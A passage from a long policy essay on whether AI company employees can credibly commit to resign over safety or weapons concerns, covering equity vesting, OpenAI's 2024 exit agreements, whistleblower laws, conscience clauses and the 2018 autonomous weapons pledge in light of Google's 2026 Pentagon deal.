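Shares granted as pay vest when they become the employee's own, which happens gradually. Vesting commonly takes four years, and sometimes nothing vests in the first few months or the first year. In a letter confirming one employee's resignation, OpenAI (2024) said that the employee's units, the form its equity then took, would stop vesting on the last day of work.

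An employee who waits four years for her shares to vest may still forfeit others if she leaves, because companies often make a new grant each year. Suppose the researcher receives $400,000 in shares every January and each grant vests evenly over four years. From the fourth grant onward, she has $1 million unvested just after each new grant, $800,000 halfway through the year, and $600,000 just before the next grant. If the share price then triples, so does the amount she would forfeit, while her conscience and her friends' opinion matter to her only as much as before. The company's success can therefore lead her to break a commitment she would have kept when she wrote it.

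Vested shares can also tie employees to a company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that staff at many leading AI companies can't readily sell their shares and often depend on tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges and controls. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one of these sales. A former employee who hopes to take part in the next one has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and Sayidali and colleagues warn that the company could use this to obtain a broad promise of silence. A stock-market listing would largely remove the problem, although staff usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell.

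### Reducing the cost in advance

The researcher's simplest precaution is to spend less than she earns. If she has saved $240,000 and spends $120,000 a year, she can go two years without pay. If she spends $300,000 a year, the same savings last less than ten months. She forfeits the same number of shares however much she has saved, but with enough savings she can lose them and still keep her house.

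Selling vested shares whenever the company allows it has a similar limit, because she would still lose the unvested ones by leaving. But she no longer depends on future tender offers, and she has less reason to care about the share price when she judges whether a release was reckless. Donating the shares has the same effect. Promising to donate unvested shares helps less, because it gives her another reason to stay, of the kind that Hatfield-Dodds ruled out in advance.

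She could also ask for more of her pay in cash. She keeps the cash she has already received whatever she does next, so a job that paid the same total in cash would leave her with much less to forfeit. Having friends outside the company also reduces V, because she would keep those friends if she left, and some of them may know of jobs. The next table uses invented figures to show how these steps together could reduce V from $1.5 million to $700,000.

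| What she would lose | Before | After | What she changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $800,000 | $400,000 | Took half of each year's share grant in cash instead, for four years |
| Pay, while she looks for work and in a less lucrative job | $400,000 | $250,000 | Lived on less and kept in touch with other employers |
| Vested shares she might be unable to sell | $200,000 | $0 | Sold or donated them at each opportunity |
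| Friends and standing | $100,000 | $50,000 | Kept up a life outside the company |

Half of the reduction comes from the cash, which the company has to agree to. The company can also reverse her reduction with a larger grant or a retention bonus, a tactic that matters most when a whole group is threatening to leave. V is therefore worth recalculating at each yearly review of the commitment. Some people leave even when V is high, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested.

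For some employees, the most serious risk of leaving is losing the right to live in the country. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer. Whether the holder resigns or is dismissed, she generally has up to 60 days after the job ends, or until her authorised stay runs out if that is sooner, to find an employer who will file a new petition, change to another status or leave the country. The same deadline applies to a spouse and children whose status depends on hers, and savings can't extend it. A visa holder who has promised to resign within 60 days of a trigger would do better to use those days to look for work before she gives notice, because the government's 60 days start only when the employment ends. That gives her about four months in all. She would be wise not to promise to resign at once, because that would halve her time.

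### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI employees learned that they could also lose shares they had already earned if they left. That May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. The termination papers gave people 60 days to sign.

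Under these terms, an employee who resigned and signed would keep her vested shares, but she could not explain why she had left. That defeats much of the purpose of a commitment meant to influence the employer. William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he posted a note about some of his work but gave no reason for leaving, and answered "no comment" when someone asked. An outsider could not have told from this whether he had kept a promise to himself, fallen out with his manager or just wanted a change.

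Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *OpenAI Exodus* puts the equity he was giving up at 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and Sayidali and colleagues value it at nearly $2 million. Because he refused, he could criticise OpenAI, but he still had a separate duty to protect its confidential information.

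In the model's terms, Kokotajlo accepted a loss larger than the researcher's V. He is not known to have made a pledge or had observers to answer to, so presumably it was mostly conscience that outweighed the money, and his k must have been several times the invented $500,000. His case may not be typical, because employees who signed would have been forbidden to mention it, and so the public heard only from someone who refused.

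OpenAI changed course within days of the report. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never used the provision and that he had not known of it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then obtained company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over its employees' equity. The signature made his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had noticed the clause. Whether the company has ever carried out such a threat also matters little to a departing employee who has 60 days to decide and cannot ask former colleagues what happened to them.

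OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances and to release former staff from non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. One participant in the discussion of *OpenAI Fallout* noticed that the announcement did not say "all" former staff. Anyone left out would still have been bound to silence, so outsiders could not easily check whether everyone had been released.

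On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

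- they would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- they would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company;
- they would support a culture in which staff can criticise them to regulators and the public;
- they would not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while many of the dangers they feared were not illegal yet. California has since written part of the second principle into law. The last principle remains the furthest from American practice.

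### Whether anyone can enforce a promise to resign

A contract probably can't hold a researcher to a promise to resign. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries generally enforce a promise only if the person who made it received something in return, or if somebody reasonably relied on it. A vow written on a private list meets neither test. Two colleagues who promise each other that they will resign come closer to a contract. But courts normally award the injured party the money they lost, and either colleague would find it hard to show that she lost money because the other stayed. A judge would also be very unlikely to order someone to stop going to work.

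A court may refuse to enforce a penalty clause under which the researcher pays her observers $200,000 if she stays, because the sum bears no relation to any harm they suffered. Her own commitment avoids the need to sue her because she places the money with a third party beforehand, although she would want a lawyer to check the terms. A signed resignation letter left with the observers is a weaker commitment than it seems, because when they send it she can still tell her manager that she wants to stay.

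In practice, the law will seldom make an employee leave. It has more influence on what she can tell other people and what the company may do to her if she tells them.

### What she may tell people

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers information, such as an unreleased model's test results, while a non-disparagement agreement covers criticism, even when the critic uses only public facts. An employee bound only by an NDA can normally still announce that she has resigned and that she disapproves of the company's conduct, but a non-disparagement agreement may forbid that announcement. Before signing any exit agreement, she should read it with a lawyer and find out what she would lose by declining.

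Confidentiality also limits how well observers can do their job. In the researcher's third draft, she promises to write to two former colleagues if the company drops a test. If the change is secret, she may have no right to tell them, and having worked there doesn't entitle them to know. In the model, q then stays low however conscientious they are. She can partly solve this by choosing triggers that show up in published documents, such as a safety report that omits a required test. For other triggers, she could promise to tell the observers only that she has reviewed her position and whether she intends to stay or leave, after checking that this reveals nothing confidential.

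A lawyer is usually a safer confidant than a friend. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to friends, journalists or the readers of a forum.

Companies sometimes write agreements broader than the law allows. After OpenAI's exit terms became public, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's approval before making disclosures to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected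 the agreements. Under an SEC rule, merely imposing an agreement that impedes people from reporting to the commission is a violation, and Sayidali and colleagues mention one case that ended in an $18 million penalty. They also cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that broad NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know the NDAs cannot be enforced.

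### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee who reports a danger, rather than discussing it with friends, now has more protection than the signatories had in 2024, though how much depends on where she works.

| | California | European Union | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law |
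| Who is protected | Employees, though only some may report dangers that break no law | Workers, contractors, former staff and others connected with them | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the law, and catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers |
| Going to the public | Not protected by the AI provisions | Protected in limited cases | Not protected |

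California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or retaliating against them for reporting one. Under the text published by FindLaw, these employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Proving why a company acted is often the hardest part. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two were unrelated and gave another reason, which she disputes, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

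The protection for reporting dangers is narrow. The statute, also on FindLaw, protects only a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that could include anyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so the protection doesn't cover an employee who reports the risk of a huge attack directed by a person.

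The law is more useful to someone whose trigger is a broken promise. California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and any employee of such a developer who has reasonable cause to believe it has broken its framework may report it to the authorities. The researcher's first draft, about a company that skips the tests in its own policy, describes a violation of this law if the policy forms part of the framework. Her later drafts go further than the statute, which lets a developer change its framework if it publishes a justification. After that, the old tests no longer bind it legally. An employee who worries that her company will openly retreat from its promises, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its policy, therefore has to rely on her own commitment.

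Her employer must also be large enough. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and as a large one if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies may well have met each definition since, as revenues and models have grown.

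Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report to their directors every quarter. The researcher could build this into her yellow line by filing a report when the company weakens a test and waiting for two updates before she decides. She may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she has a claim against retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for the belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore have no remedy if the company identified and punished her.

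The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Employee lawsuits are a more serious deterrent, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's many qualifications and unclear remedies will make these suits long and expensive.

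The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader in some ways. Besides employees, it covers contractors, job applicants and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's failure to cover relatives matters in the Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Employers cannot remove these rights by contract. But the directive works through each member state's own law and concerns breaches of EU rules, so a legal but reckless decision may fall outside it, and an employee in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

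The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help most where California's law is narrow. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, after Grassley had tried in late September to have the Senate pass it by unanimous consent. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By early December Congress was considering three wider bills on frontier AI, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws. California's protections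 would therefore survive any of the three.

An employee who won a case under Grassley's bill could get her job back and double the pay she had missed. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but lists several weaknesses that bear directly on V. Courts disagree about whether remedies of this kind include unvested equity, which may be most of what a senior researcher stands to lose. The bill also does not stop an employer from retaliating through an employee's visa. And it protects a report about a danger only if the company "failed to appropriately respond", so the employee may have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues would delete that phrase, name equity and visas explicitly, and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within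 90 days of a report.

Even with those amendments, the law would not compensate an employee for keeping a promise to resign. Whistleblower statutes compensate people whose employers have retaliated against them, so an employee who resigns without having faced retaliation still forfeits her unvested shares. If she intends to report something, she should take legal advice before giving notice, because resigning first could weaken both her protection and her claim.

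### Conscience clauses and the right to other work

An employer could lower V directly by agreeing in advance on what happens when an employee objects. A conscience clause might let her refuse certain work, move to another team, or leave on better terms than someone who quits for another job. None of the leading AI companies is known to offer such a clause as a standard term, but legislatures and other employers have tried all three.

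French journalists have the closest equivalent to a paid right to resign. Under the French labour code, a journalist who leaves because the newspaper has been sold can claim severance pay as if the employer had dismissed her. She can also claim it if she leaves because the paper's character or orientation has changed markedly, in a way that harms her honour, reputation or moral interests. A sale is clear-cut, but a change of orientation is much more open to dispute, and a journalist who relies on it may have to persuade a tribunal. Employees of an AI company could have a similar right to severance pay if they resign because a named oversight body has been abolished or, though this would be easier to contest, because the company's purpose has changed.

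Doctors and nurses in many countries may refuse to take part in abortions. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 allows this but makes an exception when treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. An AI company would probably want a similar exception, so that a security engineer could not stop work during an attack.

In 1989 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of doctors at a pharmaceutical company who had refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug because the company had discussed the drug's possible use by soldiers in a nuclear war. It held that an employer must take an employee's serious conflict of conscience into account when assigning work. The company could still dismiss the doctors if it had no other suitable work for them. A right of this kind protects employees more at a large company with many unrelated projects than at a small one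 where everyone works on the same model.

Technology companies have made informal offers to reassign employees. In 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the company's military contracts in a blog post and added that it would support employees who wanted to move to a different project. Such a statement may help someone who asks for a transfer, but it doesn't oblige her manager to find her one. American whistleblower law adds little protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill does not protect people who refuse an order. They propose adding that protection, but only for employees who reasonably believe the order is illegal.

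Reassignment suits an employee whose limits concern her own work, like the ones in Leo Gao's pledge. She can keep her promise to stay off a project and still keep her salary, shares and visa. Reassignment does little for a researcher whose red line concerns what the company releases. If she objects to releasing a model untested, moving to another team would not stop the release.

She would do better to borrow from executives' contracts. Many American executives may resign for "good reason" if the company cuts their pay, demotes them or moves their job to another city, and they then receive severance pay and sometimes shares that would otherwise have vested later. The executive usually has to give notice and allow the company about thirty days to put things right. The researcher could ask for a version built on her own trigger:

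> If the company releases a model to the public without completing the safety tests in its policy of 1 March, the employee may give notice of this within thirty days. If the company does not withdraw the model or complete the tests within thirty days of that notice, she may resign and keep the shares that would have vested over the following twelve months.

With $800,000 unvested in the middle of the year, this would let her keep $350,000. A company that expects to run its tests gives up little by agreeing, and may attract recruits who care about testing. It might still refuse because it doesn't want a court to decide whether a test was complete, or because a valuable team could leave together with its shares. The clause would also give her some financial interest in finding a breach, which is a reason to pay out only one year's shares. She is most likely to get the clause before she accepts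 the job, when the company wants her and she has nothing to forfeit.

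## Making the pledge public

An employee can publish a commitment without her employer's agreement, which she would need for a good-reason clause. Thousands of people in AI did this in 2018 by signing a pledge against autonomous weapons. In 2026 Google, which employed some of the best-known signers, agreed to supply its AI to the American military for any lawful purpose, and a colleague asked what the signers were going to do about it.

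### What an audience adds

A researcher can quietly drop a private vow, but if she has told thousands of readers that she will refuse weapons work, some of them may find out when she changes her mind. In the earlier model, publication raises q, the chance that somebody notices a broken commitment, and probably also R, what she loses if they do. Suppose she has already cut her cost of leaving to $700,000, and publishing her list raises q from 0.3 to 0.9. The cost of staying would then rise from $620,000 to $860,000, which is more than the cost of leaving, so she would leave.

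Her managers also learn where her limits are and, if they believe her, have to count her resignation as a cost of crossing one.

But publicity can make leaving more expensive. A company that plans to do military work may not want to hire someone who has promised to refuse it, and she will seldom find out why it rejected her. In the example above, the commitment fails again if wary employers add more than $160,000 to her cost of leaving. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI companies reject signers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that people there were "scared of retaliation" and felt watched. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* also includes Google's reply that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori was talking about criticising a current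 employer, which is riskier than having signed a public pledge in the past, but a cautious applicant might not see much difference. Famous scientists have less to fear because they can sign almost any pledge and still have a choice of jobs.

Public pledges also tend to be vaguely worded. Organisers want many names, so they choose words that people with different jobs and opinions can all accept, and leave out the details that would specify exactly when signers must act. Signers get credit for their principles immediately, but they may not have to give anything up for years. Until they do, readers of the list can't tell which signers would keep their word.

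### The 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* in 2018. The pledge describes these weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Signers call on governments to pass strong laws against these weapons and, because those laws do not yet exist, promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them.

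When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge in Stockholm that July, 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations had signed it. The list has since passed 5,200 signatures. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis (then its chief executive) and Shane Legg signed as individuals. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time and later became the company's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models.

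Some of the same people had previously signed letters asking the United Nations to consider new rules. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), from an information centre that serves the US Defense Department, noted that they had never before individually pledged not to develop the weapons. This was a real change, because signers could break a promise about their own conduct, unlike a request to the United Nations. The institute called the signing "concrete action", but the pledge did not require most signers to do anything that day, and anyone could join by typing their name into a form.

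Google's employees risked even less than most signers. A few weeks earlier, Google had published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and anything else designed or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It had also just confirmed that it would not renew a military contract to analyse drone footage, which many of its staff had opposed. A Google employee who signed in July was therefore promising to refuse work that her employer had already ruled out, and she would have to choose between the pledge and her job only if Google changed its policy.

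### How Google changed its position

In 2018, it was hard to judge how likely Google was to keep its pledge. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* observed that chief executive Sundar Pichai published the principles without specifying how anyone would hold the company to them.

In February 2025 Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new principles dropped the prohibitions on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Instead, Google would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweighed the risks. The 2018 version had included a similar weighing test, but it had also banned weapons outright.

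Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies ought to win. These are serious reasons for a company to reconsider military work, but their post did not mention the promises that Google was dropping. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about those promises, a spokesperson referred it to a blog post about the principles.

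Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. But Google (2026) wrote in its progress report that it had updated the principles the year before. Hassabis may have meant that the company still weighed benefits against harms. If so, he left out the change that mattered most to the people who had signed the pledge.

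In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. The Pentagon later pressed them to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google was still negotiating over classified work in April. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) relayed reports that Google had proposed contract language against using its AI for domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without a human in the loop.

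On 28 April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* gives the reported terms. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not" be used for, autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" or domestic mass surveillance. But Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

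Google told Reuters that giving the government access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. It said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A spokesperson told NBC News much the same. Geo News' *Google signs deal with Pentagon allowing use of its AI services* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Google had sought the kind of guarantees that Anthropic had.

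### Turner's campaign

Turner had spent the previous two months trying to prevent the deal, and most of what outsiders know about the signers' part in it comes from him. He was angry with several of the people he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and they have not published their versions of the same conversations.

He began in January 2026 by trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies whose officers had shot dead at least two people. After the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he turned to the military deal. He concentrated on Dean, partly because he thought managers could easily break up a large coalition, and partly because he believed Google could not do without Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean had publicly criticised the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass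 surveillance of Americans, and in March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

The brief offers some evidence that a public stand can change what other people expect. According to press reports that month, some officials hesitated to rely on Google because its staff had forced it out of a military contract in 2018, and they worried it might back out again. The signatures of Google employees on the brief reportedly added to this concern. Here, though, the signal reached the customer, and any hesitation was too brief to stop the deal.

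The pledge was important to Turner's plan because he believed it already obliged Dean to leave if Google signed. Dean had accepted that limit in 2018, so Turner did not think he had to persuade him to adopt a new one. Turner met him for lunch in March with a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body to monitor them. He has not disclosed what Dean said, except that Dean did not take up his suggestion to lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never gave Turner their assessment. He learned of the deal through a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

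Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, since otherwise he would expect the contract to contain at least some binding limits. This inference seems weak. The Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use" from all its AI suppliers, and Turner accepts that it would have rejected his proposal. He points out that Google could still have refused the deal, but Dean might have threatened to leave and failed to persuade the company to refuse. The public knows only that Dean stayed at Google for a time after the deal.

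Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June, six weeks after the report of the deal, and published his account in July. He had already been wondering whether to leave, and thinks he would otherwise have stayed a few more months. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on security for Android, Google's phone software, also resigned over the contract. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that he found the decision "unavoidable". Liguori and another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left in October. *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* (Financial Express) attributes Liguori's decision mainly to Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and reports that Kirsch considered the company's oversight of such work inadequate. Nobody has compared how many signers and non-signers left, so these resignations do not show whether the pledge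 made anyone more likely to leave.

### Whether selling a model counts as support

Turner's case against the signers who stayed depends on the word "support". He notes that in 2026 the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. American law does not ban these weapons. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department largely decides what is appropriate. Google has agreed to any lawful use and cannot veto particular operations. Turner concludes that someone who stays at Google to build its best models is supporting the development of autonomous weapons.

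One reply is that permitting a use is different from supporting it. Both sides have disclaimed the use that matters most here, weapons that operate without human involvement, which the Pentagon has said it has no interest in developing. IBTimes UK adds that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets. Turner answers that Google cannot know what happens on a classified network, and that wearing a blindfold does not remove responsibility. He regards the "should not" in the contract as non-binding. He may well be right, but the public has seen only leaked extracts, and a lawyer would want to read the whole contract before judging.

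Google's principles suggest another reply. Under both versions, it matters whether the company provides a general-purpose tool or builds something specially for a customer. People use Gemini to draft emails and write software, and the Pentagon uses it too. Someone who improves it for all its users is less closely connected to a weapon than someone who designs its targeting system. Without this distinction, the pledge would be almost impossible to keep. If helping to make a tool available to weapons developers were a breach, Dean would have been in breach on the day he signed, because they could already use TensorFlow, the software for building AI models that Google had been giving away since 2015.

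The military contracts only partly fit this defence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under the July 2025 agreements, the companies were to exchange information with the department and build prototypes to improve "military advantage" or military decision-making, with applications including warfighting. Google's reported duty to adjust safety filters on request also goes beyond selling a finished product. None of this proves that Google worked on an autonomous weapon, and by September the government had not released the records of its classified deployment.

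The answer therefore depends on how broadly a signer reads the word:

| What "support" covers | Did a leader of Gemini break the pledge by staying? | Difficulty with this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with a system the signer knows to be an autonomous weapon | No, on the public evidence | The signer can comply by not finding out |
| Knowingly supplying a military that wants such weapons, with no power to prevent that use | Probably, if he keeps improving the model it receives | He may have opposed the sale and had no say in it |
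| Contributing anything that makes such weapons easier to build | Yes | Almost everyone in AI would be in breach |

The middle reading seems the most reasonable. "Support" must cover more than "participate", or the signers would not have needed both words, and a promise that signers can keep by staying ignorant is of little use to anyone else. On that reading, Google DeepMind, which signed as an organisation and makes the models, would find it harder than any of its employees to argue that it has kept the pledge. A junior researcher who works on medical uses of Gemini would find it easier. Dean and Hassabis fall somewhere in between, because they led the work but, as far as outsiders know, did not make the final decision to sell. But the narrow reading isn't absurd, and the pledge contains no definition that rules it out.

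### Explain, renounce or quit

Turner sees three honest options for a signer whose company has made such a deal. She can explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that she no longer stands by it and explain why, or leave. He objects most to signers who stay and say nothing while their names remain on the list.

This demand is more persuasive than the claim that every signer had to resign, because it doesn't require settling what "support" means. A signer who prefers the narrow reading can say so in a paragraph. One who now agrees with Hassabis and Manyika that democracies need military AI can say that, and people will at least know not to rely on her earlier promise. Confidentiality is only a partial excuse for silence, because an employee who can't discuss a classified contract can still explain how she interprets a sentence she signed in public.

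When a signer stays and objects only in private, her pledge loses public value because outsiders cannot tell whether she is resisting quietly or has given up. She might argue that she has more influence this way, and Turner knew of one senior person who worked hard against the deal from inside. But Turner warns that if signers stay silent when it matters, everyone will learn to discount what they promise next.

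On 5 August 2026 Dean announced that the next day would be his last at Google after 27 years. In his message, quoted in *Who is Jeff Dean?* (2026), he said that he and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering. Turner then added a note to his essay, in which he welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon deal.

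Turner's verdict seems too generous to the pledge, whether or not it is right about Dean. Dean left a hundred days after the report of the deal, for a reason that would have made sense without the deal. Hindustan Times' *Google’s 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years* reports that Google is a founding investor in his new company, and Pichai said that the two companies would collaborate on research into machine-learning systems. "Support" could be read so broadly that Dean is still in breach, or so narrowly that he never was and the pledge did not require him to resign. Hassabis remains at Google, where he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, in the same reorganisation.

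### What the pledge left out

A private commitment with the parts described earlier would have settled much of this argument in advance. The 2018 pledge has few of them.

| Part | In the 2018 pledge | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Participating in or supporting autonomous weapons, with "support" undefined | Signers and critics could disagree about whether the deal counted |
| Observer | Nobody named | A colleague took on the job |
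| Promised action | To refrain, with nothing about resigning, objecting or explaining | Turner had to infer that Dean should leave |
| Deadline | None | A departure after a hundred days could count as compliance or as coincidence |
| Rule for changing it | None | Signers could drop the promise without telling anyone |

The lack of an observer did the most damage. More than 5,000 people signed and anyone could read the text, but when Google changed its principles in February 2025, nobody was responsible for asking the signers there what they intended to do. That would have been a good time to ask, because Google had removed its own prohibition but had not yet signed the classified deal. Turner took up the question a year later, on his own initiative and at some risk to his job.

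A smaller episode in Turner's account shows the same weakness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, also signed the pledge. In February 2026 he chaired the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was holding a conference in Paris. Turner says that Russell agreed on stage to push for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and that the association promised to poll its members. Neither the poll nor the statement appeared. Russell had warned that he might not have time before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, and he called the government's conduct an "extortion racket" in front of the audience. But each person in a large audience can assume that somebody else will follow up, and although hundreds of people heard that there would be a poll, Turner seems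 to have been almost alone in asking about it afterward.

An individual who signs a general pledge can add the missing parts herself. She could post the pledge on her own website and write below it that if her employer agrees to provide a model she works on to a military without a binding ban on autonomous weapons, she will publish an explanation, a withdrawal or her resignation within sixty days. This commits her to one of Turner's three options by a deadline. She should treat credible press reports of such an agreement as sufficient if the company has not denied them, because Google never announced its deal to staff. She also needs to name someone who will ask her for the statement on day sixty-one.

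### Research on promises and codes

Experimental evidence that publicity makes people keep their word is mixed. In Iowa in the 1970s, the psychologists Michael Pallak and William Cummings asked homeowners to try to save energy. Those who agreed to let the researchers publish their names increased their energy use by less than those who made the same commitment privately. But in 2009 Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported that law students worked less on legal problems after an experimenter had taken note of their intention to study hard. The researchers thought that this recognition had made the students feel as if they had already become the people they wanted to be. Admiration from colleagues could have a similar effect on a scientist who signs a pledge. These experiments suggest how publicity might affect signers, but neither involved giving up a career, so they provide little evidence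 about how often signers would resign.

Like public pledges, professional codes set out standards in public before anyone faces a particular decision. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional body in computing, applies to everyone in the field, whether or not they have promised to follow it. Communications of the ACM describes it as aspirational guidance rather than a rigid set of rules.

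*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affected what software developers said they would do. The researchers recruited 63 students and 105 American professionals, nearly all of whom said that ethical behaviour was important for success. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 34 students and 56 professionals that the company was built on strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that it was built on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

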